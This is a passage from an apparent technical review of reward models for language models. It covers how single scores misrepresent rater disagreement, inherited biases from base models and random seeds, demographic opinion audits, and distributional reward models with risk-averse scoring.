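Part of the problem may be how a single score generalises. A reward model scores new replies from their text, often using features such as length and format, and raters disagree about both. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer the longer of two replies and 40% always prefer the shorter. To match the vote on every pair, the scores of a short, a medium and a long reply would all have to be 0.41 apart. That is impossible, because if each reply scores 0.41 above the next shorter one, the long reply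 scores twice that above the short one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons predicts that 57% of raters will prefer the longer reply for neighbouring lengths and 63% for the two extremes, although the true share is always 60%. The model therefore becomes more confident as two replies differ more on a feature that divides raters, even though the raters' split stays the same.

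Gaps may therefore mainly measure how different two replies are, rather than how many people prefer the better one. The table supports this reading. The models were clearly less confident on agreed ties, so they can detect when two replies are about equally good, but they were about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed preferences. Padmakumar and colleagues found something similar with paraphrases. Their original model's error was 18 points on near-identical pairs and 24 points on other pairs.

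The way Zhang and colleagues defined their groups may add to the effect. Their diverging pairs exclude cases where no rater had more than a slight preference, but their agreed pairs include them. The diverging group therefore contains more pairs whose replies are strikingly different. A fairer test would compare diverging and agreed pairs on which individual raters had equally strong preferences. Without that test, the finding shows that developers can't infer disagreement from the gap, but it doesn't show how much smaller the gap would be on an otherwise similar pair that raters agreed about.

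### Twenty-five ratings per example

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured opinion much more finely in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as one for a metaphor about time. For each of 750 replies, they collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5, and for each of 500 pairs of replies, 25 comparisons. When raters are evenly divided on a pair, the vote share has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 25 raters, compared with 25 points with four.

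The team tested six reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, all built on Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. They measured the rank correlation between the difference in a model's scores for the two replies in a pair and the average human preference, first on all pairs and then on those with the most disagreement. For the best of the six, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.17 on the most disputed 65%. For the newer of two Skywork models, it fell from 0.16 to zero. Correlations also fell on pairs that raters judged to be of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that on these pairs, reward models score one reply well above another that people like just as much.

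Some of this decline is inevitable. Pairs count as disputed when the votes for the two replies are nearly equal, so the average preferences on those pairs lie close together and much of the remaining variation is chance. Even an excellent reward model would correlate less well with them. The same study also scored replies by the probability an ordinary language model assigned them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation fell only from 0.43 to 0.29. If the narrower range of preferences were the only cause, reward models should have kept about the same fraction of their correlation, but they kept less. This suggests another cause but doesn't prove one, because the pairs come from just 50 prompts.

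These results make it unlikely that the earlier finding was an artifact of using four-rater panels. They are weaker evidence about the effect of sparse training labels, because the six models were trained on other datasets. They also don't show that reward models favor one group of raters. A correlation near zero on disputed pairs means the scores poorly predict which reply is slightly more popular. This could happen if the scores consistently match a minority's preferences, or if they follow no consistent pattern.

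### Which replies win with language-model judges

To find a consistent side, researchers have to look at which replies win. Some evidence comes from language-model judges, which developers prompt to compare or grade replies and often use in place of reward models. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard judging prompt on their two datasets. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed preferences, but on only 42.6% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often, on 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed preferences.

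When raters disagreed about whether the assistant should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both replies were refusals, the judge usually chose one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that did not (77% against 12%). Refusals that flatly said the assistant could not comply lost 71% of the time. On ambiguous requests, replies that answered several possible readings scored an average of 8.5 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.9.

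The same tendencies appeared in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to grade replies to real users' prompts. Zhang and colleagues used one of their disagreement-detecting reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts, then read them. In 21 cases some systems had complied and others had refused, and the grader scored the complying reply higher every time. In another six cases a system had asked for clarification, and the grader preferred a different reply in five of them. A developer whose assistant refuses whenever some users would want it to will therefore get a lower score, although many people might endorse that policy.

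This is a consistent side in a dispute about how assistants should behave, but it does not identify a group of people. The raters who favour compliance might share a religion, political views, a profession or nothing, and MultiPref has no profile of their beliefs that could settle the question.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with groups whose opinions are already known. The models are Beaver, Starling, UltraRM, LLM-Blender and three from the OpenAssistant project. The group opinions come mainly from OpinionQA, a collection of 493 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

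A reward model doesn't answer surveys, so Elle turned its scores into a distribution of opinions. The model scored each possible answer $c$ to a question $q$ as if it were an assistant's reply, and a softmax converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle then measured how far these shares were from a group's actual answers, using the Wasserstein distance for ordered options. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move multiplied by the number of steps it would have to travel. Elle divided it by the largest possible distance, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over all the questions to get an alignment between 0 and 1.

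Suppose a question has three ordered answers and the model scores them 1, 0 and 0, which gives shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. If a group's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is about 0.09 out of a possible 2, and the alignment is 0.96.

Reward models' overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, where Elle used a distance suited to unordered options, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models. This spread is hard to interpret because the softmax depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the model's ranking unchanged but makes its opinions look more extreme.

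Elle ranked the groups by their alignment with each model and compared the rankings. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, so a group close to one model tended to be close to the others. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and people who named neither a major party nor "independent" as their affiliation also ranked high, while people with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups ranked low.

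The models' agreement varied by trait. The correlation was 0.91 within income groups, 0.83 within parties and 0.80 within age groups, but only 0.30 within ethnic groups. The low correlations for gender (0.43) and US citizenship (0.05) need careful interpretation because each trait has only two groups, so any two models either agree completely (1) or disagree completely (−1). The gender figure means that six of the seven models were closer to the same sex, and the citizenship figure means that the models split five to two.

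The models agreed less on PRISM, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the trait, perhaps because its participants all rated replies to different prompts.

Elle also tried to shift the scores by adding demographic information to the prompt. One version gave a short self-description, another told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, and a third stated the trait through a survey question and its answer. None of them reliably brought these models closer to the group described. The effects were statistically detectable but small (effect sizes of 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06), and most models matched a group better without the extra text.

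The models differed more on tests of stereotyping. The BBQ benchmark includes questions that the context doesn't answer, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, and offers "unknown" as an option. Beaver never gave that option the highest score, while the smaller Pythia model favoured it. On a second benchmark, UltraRM and LLM-Blender tended to score stereotyped sentences above their opposites, and several other models showed little preference. These differences fit poorly with the idea that all seven models reflect one group's outlook. However, all seven answered BBQ's questions about disabled people less accurately than those about some other groups.

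### Other reasons for the shared ranking

Models may share a ranking of groups for reasons other than shared opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models appear closest to whichever groups give the most varied answers. This pattern appeared in several surveys, including Pew's, using the alignment measure that Elle later extended to reward models.

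For example, suppose a model scores four ordered answers equally, at 25% each. One group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another's split 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Both groups lean toward the first answer and the model doesn't lean either way, yet its alignment is 0.83 with the first group and 0.63 with the second. Any reward model with fairly even scores would rank the two groups in this order.

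Elle's results seem to fit this pattern at least partly. People with strong ideologies, who probably answer political questions more uniformly, rank low, and people outside the main parties rank high. Comparing each group's rank with the spread of its answers would show how much of the 0.67 remains after accounting for that spread. Without that check, the audit is weak evidence that the models share anyone's views.

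Even a real resemblance between a reward model and a group would not show that the group's ratings caused it. Starling's developers trained it largely on rankings by another AI model, so no group of human raters could have shaped it directly. The resemblance could also come from the base model, which had absorbed opinions from its training text before any training on ratings. The seven reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may rank the groups differently. To show that raters are responsible, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on different groups' ratings of the same replies, then check whether each copy moves towards the views of the group whose ratings it was trained on.

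## The view that the side taken depends on the base model and the random seed

Researchers have also run the reverse of that experiment, training different base models on identical ratings, so any difference between the resulting reward models must come from something other than the raters.

In this section, a reward model's choice between two replies is arbitrary if it depends on something that no rater chose. The base model is a systematic cause of such choices because reward models built from the same base tend to lean the same way. The random seed is the number that determines the random steps of training, such as setting the reward head's initial weights and shuffling the data. Its effect is random because nobody can predict which way a given seed will push the scores.

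The side a reward model takes can be arbitrary without being meaningless, because the base model's leanings come from text that people wrote. But nobody asked those people to rate replies or chose them to represent the assistant's users.

There is good evidence that the base model affects a reward model's scores. The random seed also changes them, but researchers have barely tested whether its effect is largest where raters disagree.

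### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Most tests of a reward model score replies that researchers have picked. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every possible single-token reply. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from the fixed vocabulary that a language model reads and writes. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000. The team asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored each token as the reply, and ranked the results. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token reply.

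They applied it to ten reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public benchmark. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, and "wonder" and "hope" nearly as high. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" high.

The contrast is less stark than those top words suggest. In the Llama-based model, "LOVE" scored only 0.11 below "freedom", which corresponds to a 53% preference for "freedom". Lower-case "love" scored about a point below "LOVE". If capitalization can change a score that much, a single word's score is only a rough guide to values.

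The base model alone accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. But adding each model's benchmark position to the regression reduced the base model's weight to 0.05, against 0.69 for benchmark position. The base model's effect therefore looks tiny, but the two factors are hard to separate with ten models. The three highest-ranked models on the benchmark were built on Gemma and the next six on Llama, so benchmark position partly reflects the base model.

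Common words tended to score higher, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. In eight of the ten models, this held after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was. The pattern is another hint of pretraining's influence, because a language model trained to predict text assigns common words higher probabilities, and raters have no obvious reason to prefer them.

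### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between "freedom" and "love". They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary that psychologists had sorted into agency, which covers individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion, which covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship). For each model and question, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

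On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that Llama-based models score words like "success" highly whatever the question.

The effect was medium-sized, with the groups 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart. If the ranks followed two bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The lean is also only relative, because both kinds of model put more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

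A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group of models that ranked the words higher as answers to "best" also ranked them higher as answers to "worst", so those differences are poor evidence about what the models score as good.

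### The same lean before any ratings

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they are built from should already have them. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the usual reversal on negative questions. The pattern appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the original pretrained versions, which had learned only to predict text, so training on preferences cannot have created it.

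They also compared the two language models across their whole shared vocabulary, using a result from the mathematics of RLHF. With a drift penalty of weight $\tau$, the best possible model has probabilities proportional to $\pi_1 e^{r/\tau}$, where $\pi_1$ is the starting model. Reversing this, any two language models define an implicit reward that would turn one into the other:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

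where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt. The raw ratio gives absurd weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, so the team multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. Suppose Gemma gives a word a 10% chance and Llama gives it 60%. The log ratio is 1.79 and the average is 0.35, so the word scores 0.63. A stray symbol whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

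To validate the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the measure correctly identified those words. They then used it to estimate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion. The gap usually grew with model size, which suggests that larger base models will not remove the difference. But these comparisons used a single question.

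### Different base models, identical ratings

The ten public reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss. One set of runs used about 77,000 preferences collected by the developer Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a separate dataset.

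In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's rose for communion words such as "families". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. The source of the preferences had little effect, but largely removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 preference pairs or more.

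MultiPref and PRISM each supply fewer than 60,000 comparisons, so reward models trained on either could well keep some of their base model's lean.

There were two exceptions to the narrowing. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their difference from Llama did not shrink during the Skywork runs and persisted with 106,000 pairs. The other exception was a pair of public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, which still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers had added a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have preserved the base model's leanings, but they did not test this.

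The controlled runs used fixed random seeds, so they do not measure how much the gap would change with another seed. But the lean was in the same direction across different amounts of data and in ten public models from several developers, which would be surprising if seeds were the cause.

### Evidence from whole replies

One-word answers are a narrow test because raters usually compare full replies, so their ratings contain little direct information about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love". The base model probably has more influence on the scores of these unusual inputs than on those of typical replies. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring replies of several tokens and found similar patterns, but they reported those searches for only one model.

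*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected replies from eight language models to 977 prompts and had many reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family the Allen Institute for AI derived from Llama) ranked their own family's replies higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The base model therefore affects how reward models rank ordinary replies too, though a preference for familiar phrasing need not involve values.

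The same benchmark has a subset called Ties, made up of questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the correct answers' scores should differ less from each other than from the wrong answers' scores. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same combined preference data, the best one built on Qwen scored 87.6 on Ties, compared with 76.4 for Llama and 60.6 for an early version of Tulu. Their average scores across the whole benchmark were much closer, from 68.2 to 73.3. The base model therefore seems to affect how far apart a reward model scores equally correct answers, although scoring wrong answers too high also lowers the Ties result. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) likewise found large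 differences in performance when only the base model changed.

The common practice of building the reward model and the assistant from the same line of models could magnify an inherited lean. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked much less well when the two came from different lines, which gives developers a reason to match them. The lean can then count twice, in the assistant's starting probabilities and in the reward. Suppose the starting model already favours one reply by 2 to 1 and the reward model scores that reply just 0.2 higher. With a weak penalty ($\tau = 0.1$), the optimal odds are $2 \times e^{2}$, or about 15 to 1.

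### Variation between random seeds

An early study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), separated randomness in pretraining from randomness in reward-model training. The team pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

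The 25 models performed similarly on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, held-out accuracy on conversations with an assistant averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Pairs that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. When the team trained a language model with PPO on a summarisation task, the reward models' rankings of its outputs diverged further.

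These results make it hard to separate systematic causes from random ones. A released base model influences everyone who builds on it in the same way, but some of its leanings may be accidents of one pretraining run. Retraining only the reward model with new seeds would not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than averaging ones from the same run, but it did not remove errors that all the models shared.

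Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much the scores themselves vary across ten identically trained reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The variance of a reply's score across the ten models ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and increasing the gap between two replies from 0 to 2 points would move the predicted preference from 50% to 88%. The gaps also varied substantially across the models, so the models differed by more than a constant added to every score.

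The ten models were ten reward heads on one shared network. The team trained the network with one head, froze the network, added nine more heads and trained only the heads for half a pass through the data. Some of the variation between heads may therefore be left over from their random starting weights. Ten full training runs might have less of this leftover variation, but their hidden states would differ too. Variation between heads is also distinct from disagreement between raters. Ten heads could all give a reward gap of 0.41 to a pair that split raters six to four, or give widely different scores to a reply that every rater liked.

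*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data efficiently, provides the closest test of whether seeds matter most when no answer is better than the others. To check its methods, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with five seeds and tested each version on RewardBench 2. The standard deviation was 7.2 points on the Ties subset, compared with 1.9 to 3.6 points on the other subsets. Five further runs with one fixed seed varied by only 0.8 points on Ties, so nearly all of the variation came from the seed.

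Ties is also the smallest subset, with 102 prompts, and scores on smaller tests vary more. The next smallest has 160 prompts and a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If chance on individual prompts were the only cause of this variation, shrinking that subset to 102 prompts would raise its standard deviation to about 3.9, well below the 7.2 for Ties. However, a standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise. The result suggests that seeds have an unusually large effect on how reward models handle equally good answers, but choosing between answers such as "red" and "green" doesn't involve anyone's lasting values.

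The safety subset tests when an assistant should refuse a request, which is closer to a conflict of values. Its standard deviation was the second highest, at 3.6 points, even though it has 450 prompts. On safety, the runs with the fixed seed improved on the base model by an average of 54.6 points, compared with 45.3 for the five different seeds. A developer who trains one reward model could therefore get a noticeably different policy on refusals by chance. However, Malik and colleagues designed these prompts to avoid areas where users might disagree about the right response, so the subset is an imperfect test of disputed cases.

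### Why split votes may leave the choice to the base model

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled ratings cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. If the ratings give no clear direction, something else may determine which reply scores higher, though none of these studies tested this inference. However, an even split is not the same as having no data, because when the model is trained on all the labels, an even split pulls the score gap towards zero.

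A small calculation shows how the base model could still decide. Suppose the base model's hidden states initially favour reply A over B by a gap of 1. Limited training can be represented by a penalty for moving away from that starting gap. If $k$ of $n$ raters prefer A, the reward model minimises

$$-k\log\sigma(\Delta) - (n-k)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta - 1)^2$$

With four raters, a unanimous vote for B overcomes the base model's initial lean toward A and puts B ahead by 0.5. A 3–1 vote for B exactly cancels the lean, and a 2–2 vote leaves A ahead by 0.5. If the base model had favoured B by the same amount, the 2–2 vote would have left B ahead by 0.5, so the base model determines the winner when the raters are evenly split. More ratings shrink the inherited gap (to about 0.09 with 40 evenly split votes), which fits the narrowing that Christian and colleagues observed.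 A random seed that shifted the starting gap would have the same effect as the base model's lean.

The calculation can explain which reply gets the higher reward when raters disagree, but it predicts a smaller gap between the two rewards than when raters are unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of about the same size in both cases, so something else must enlarge the gaps when raters disagree, perhaps the way reward models generalise from features such as length.

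Elle's audit found similar rankings of demographic groups across seven reward models, and in 2025 Christian and colleagues found that reward models generally ranked terms for sex and the phrase "Black people" far lower than users of a public ranking website did. Independent seeds would not push so many models in the same direction. Shared preference data could, and so could base models trained on much of the same text. This evidence therefore counts against seeds as the main cause, but not against base models.

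A direct test would be to train reward models on MultiPref from several base models, with several seeds each, and count how often they pick different winners on pairs where raters diverge and on pairs where they agree. Some extra reversals on diverging pairs would be expected even from accurate models, because their scores should be nearly equal when the vote is close. Frequent reversals in which each model prefers its winner by a large margin would be much stronger evidence that the base model or the seed influences which side a reward model takes.

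## The view that a reward model should predict the spread of ratings

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can represent disagreement between raters only as a small gap between two replies' scores, but two replies that everyone likes equally should also have a small gap. A distributional reward model avoids this problem by predicting a probability distribution over scores for each reply. A reply that everyone finds adequate and a reply that half the raters love and half hate could then have the same average score but very different spreads.

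These models detect some disagreement that single scores miss, though so far only weakly. Most of them predict each reply's spread separately, so even with better training, the spreads can't show whether two raters want different replies or one of them gives higher marks overall.

### Four ways to represent a spread

In all of these models, a reply's score depends on the hidden context, so picking a rater at random is like drawing a score from the reply's distribution. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the probability that the score drawn for A is higher than the score drawn for B.

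The simplest design comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proposed it alongside their theorem that single scores follow Borda count. The reward head outputs two numbers for each reply, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a normal distribution. If the draws for A and B are independent, the loss for a rater who prefers A is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

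where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

The votes contain information about a reply's spread because a divisive reply wins and loses by smaller margins than a bland one with the same mean. For example, a divisive reply and a bland one might both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Against a poor reply with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the bland reply wins 99.8% of the votes and the divisive one only 74%. Against a good reply with a mean of 2 and the same small spread, the bland reply almost always loses, while the divisive one still wins 26%. But most replies appear in only one comparison, so the network has to generalise from votes on similar replies.

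A normal distribution has only one peak, so if half the raters score a reply 1 and half score it 5, this model can only predict a wide peak centred on 3, a score that nobody gave.

A model with fixed categories can represent both peaks. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This calculation uses only the order of the ten scores, so we can't tell from comparisons whether the scores are evenly spaced.

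*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a similar model that needs no new reward head because it uses the probabilities that the language model's own output layer assigns to a set of ratings. The paper also proves that each training label pushes the chosen reply's probability towards the top rating and the rejected reply's towards the bottom one. It presents this as an advantage, because wide gaps give a strong signal for training an assistant. But when each pair has only one label, two replies that people like about equally could end up at opposite ends of the scale, unless conflicting labels on similar pairs prevent this.

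Quantile models fix the probabilities and predict the scores instead. One output might be the score below which 10% of ratings fall, the next the score for 20%, and so on. For the 10% output, training penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles where 10% of the ratings lie below it. Nicolai Dorka built such a reward model in 2024. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Diffusion Reward Models* that the predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 40% score is higher than the 50% score, and that the predictions for extreme ratings are unstable.

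Their own model, from September 2026, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses a method from image generation. During training, the team adds random noise to a known rating and trains a small network to predict that noise from the noisy rating and the reply's hidden state. To score a new reply, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can cluster around any number of peaks. The runs happen in parallel, so scoring takes only about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model.

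The hidden states come from an existing single-score reward model, which the team left unchanged. The new model's predictions about disagreement must therefore come from information already in those hidden states.

### Fixing the scale

The mean-and-variance loss has a gap that limits what its standard deviations mean. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number $c$, and the fraction inside $\Phi$ becomes

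$$\frac{c\mu_A-c\mu_B}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_A^2+c^2\sigma_B^2}}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}$$

Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged. A model with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 predicts the same votes as one with means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 10. A standard deviation of 2 therefore does not by itself show how much raters disagree.

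A common multiplier preserves the ratio between two spreads, so the model could still identify which of two replies is more divisive. Comparing spreads across prompts is harder because raters compare only replies to the same prompt, so a different multiplier for each prompt would fit their votes equally well. Developers need to compare prompts to find the contested ones, but only the network's shared weights keep the scales of different prompts consistent.

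Fang and colleagues, who proved the general result about multiplying by one number, fix the scale with extra labels that they call anchors. They choose two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and label each reply by whether its quality exceeds each one. In effect, every reply is bad, normal or good. Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the probabilities that the reply exceeds the lower and the upper threshold, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the values at which $\Phi$ equals those probabilities. Then

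$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

For example, the thresholds could be −1 and 1. If 84% of raters would place a reply above the lower threshold and 50% above the upper one, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 98% instead of 84% would place it above the lower threshold, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 1. A single threshold would not be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

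In the experiments, though, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language-model judges, not from raters, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. Each reply got a single label from one scorer, which does not directly show how many people would call the reply good. The anchors give the spread a unit, but the unit partly reflects how predictable the scorer's labels are.

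Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the spread gave little information beyond the average. Anchors weakened that correlation and improved accuracy on one benchmark. After training on MultiPref, a 3-billion-parameter model with labels from one of the DeepSeek judges scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same design without anchors. On a benchmark of real users' preferences, the two scored 58.2% and 57.7%. The anchored model had learned from a strong judge as well as from the raters, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it predicted disagreement better.

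Raters' answers can set the scale if they include how strongly each rater prefers a reply. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of less than 0.5 between the two draws as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. They then train the model to match the share of raters who gave each answer. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would now make the model predict fewer ties, so the raters' answers determine the scale.

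### A test with two mixed standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether distributional models could detect a conflict that the researchers had put into the data. They used the relabelled mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier. They measured how much of the variation in scores the replies themselves explained:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\operatorname{E}(\sigma^2)}$$

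The numerator is the variance of the mean score across replies, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within a reply's score distribution. A value of 1 means that hidden context makes no difference. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change the ratio.

| Training labels | Mean and variance | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
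| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both models when the two kinds of label were combined, although neither model was given any information that there were two kinds. The absolute values mean little on their own, because 0.53 indicates mixed standards in one model and a single standard in the other. Developers can therefore use the measure to compare datasets, but not to decide whether a single dataset contains a conflict.

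The team then used the spread to choose between safe and unsafe replies. They scored each reply by the 1% quantile of its distribution, which is called risk-averse scoring. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. An unsafe reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 would score about −2.7, while a safe reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score about −0.2. The next table shows how often each model, trained on the combined labels, scored the unsafe reply higher when the prompt was designed to elicit one.

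| Model and scoring rule | Preferred the unsafe reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed categories, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed categories, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the reward model safer only when the researchers also penalised the spread. When they scored replies by the average predicted rating alone, both distributional models preferred unsafe replies more often than the single-score model did. With the penalty, the categorical model chose the unsafe reply in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single-score model. A model trained only on harmlessness labels was safer still, but useless for judging helpfulness.

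This was a favourable test because the relabelling made two clear standards conflict on the same kinds of prompt. Real disagreements are more varied and often affect only a small part of the data.

Risk-averse scoring also gives the most dissatisfied raters something close to a veto. If 95% of raters give a reply 5 and the rest give it 1, its 1% quantile is 1, so it scores below a reply that everybody rates 2. Such a veto makes sense when their objection is that a reply helps someone commit a crime. For the user writing about a loss, the same rule could favour a bland reply over both the religious and the secular one, even if almost everyone preferred one of those two.

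Later studies found that penalising spread also improves selection among ordinary replies. Fang and colleagues had a reward model pick one of several replies written by an assistant. Picking by a lower quantile gave better results, as judged by a larger reward model. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean and gained between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. These tests measured correctness or general quality, so they don't show that penalising spread spared anyone a reply they would have hated.

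### Detecting pairs that divide raters

A stricter test uses disagreements that arose naturally. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then measured how well the models identified pairs where some raters clearly preferred one reply and others clearly preferred the other. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

For the mean-and-variance model, the warning sign was a small gap between the means combined with large standard deviations, with their relative weights tuned on separate data. For HelpSteer2, the team also trained a model to predict what share of raters would give a reply each of the five possible ratings. Its warning sign was the predicted probability of a 1 multiplied by that of a 5, which is high only if the model expects both extremes.

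The mean-and-variance model had an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the five-rating model had an AUROC of 0.65. Single-score models reached at most 0.49. The mean-and-variance model was also as accurate as single-score models at predicting individual preferences, at 66.4% and 68.4%.

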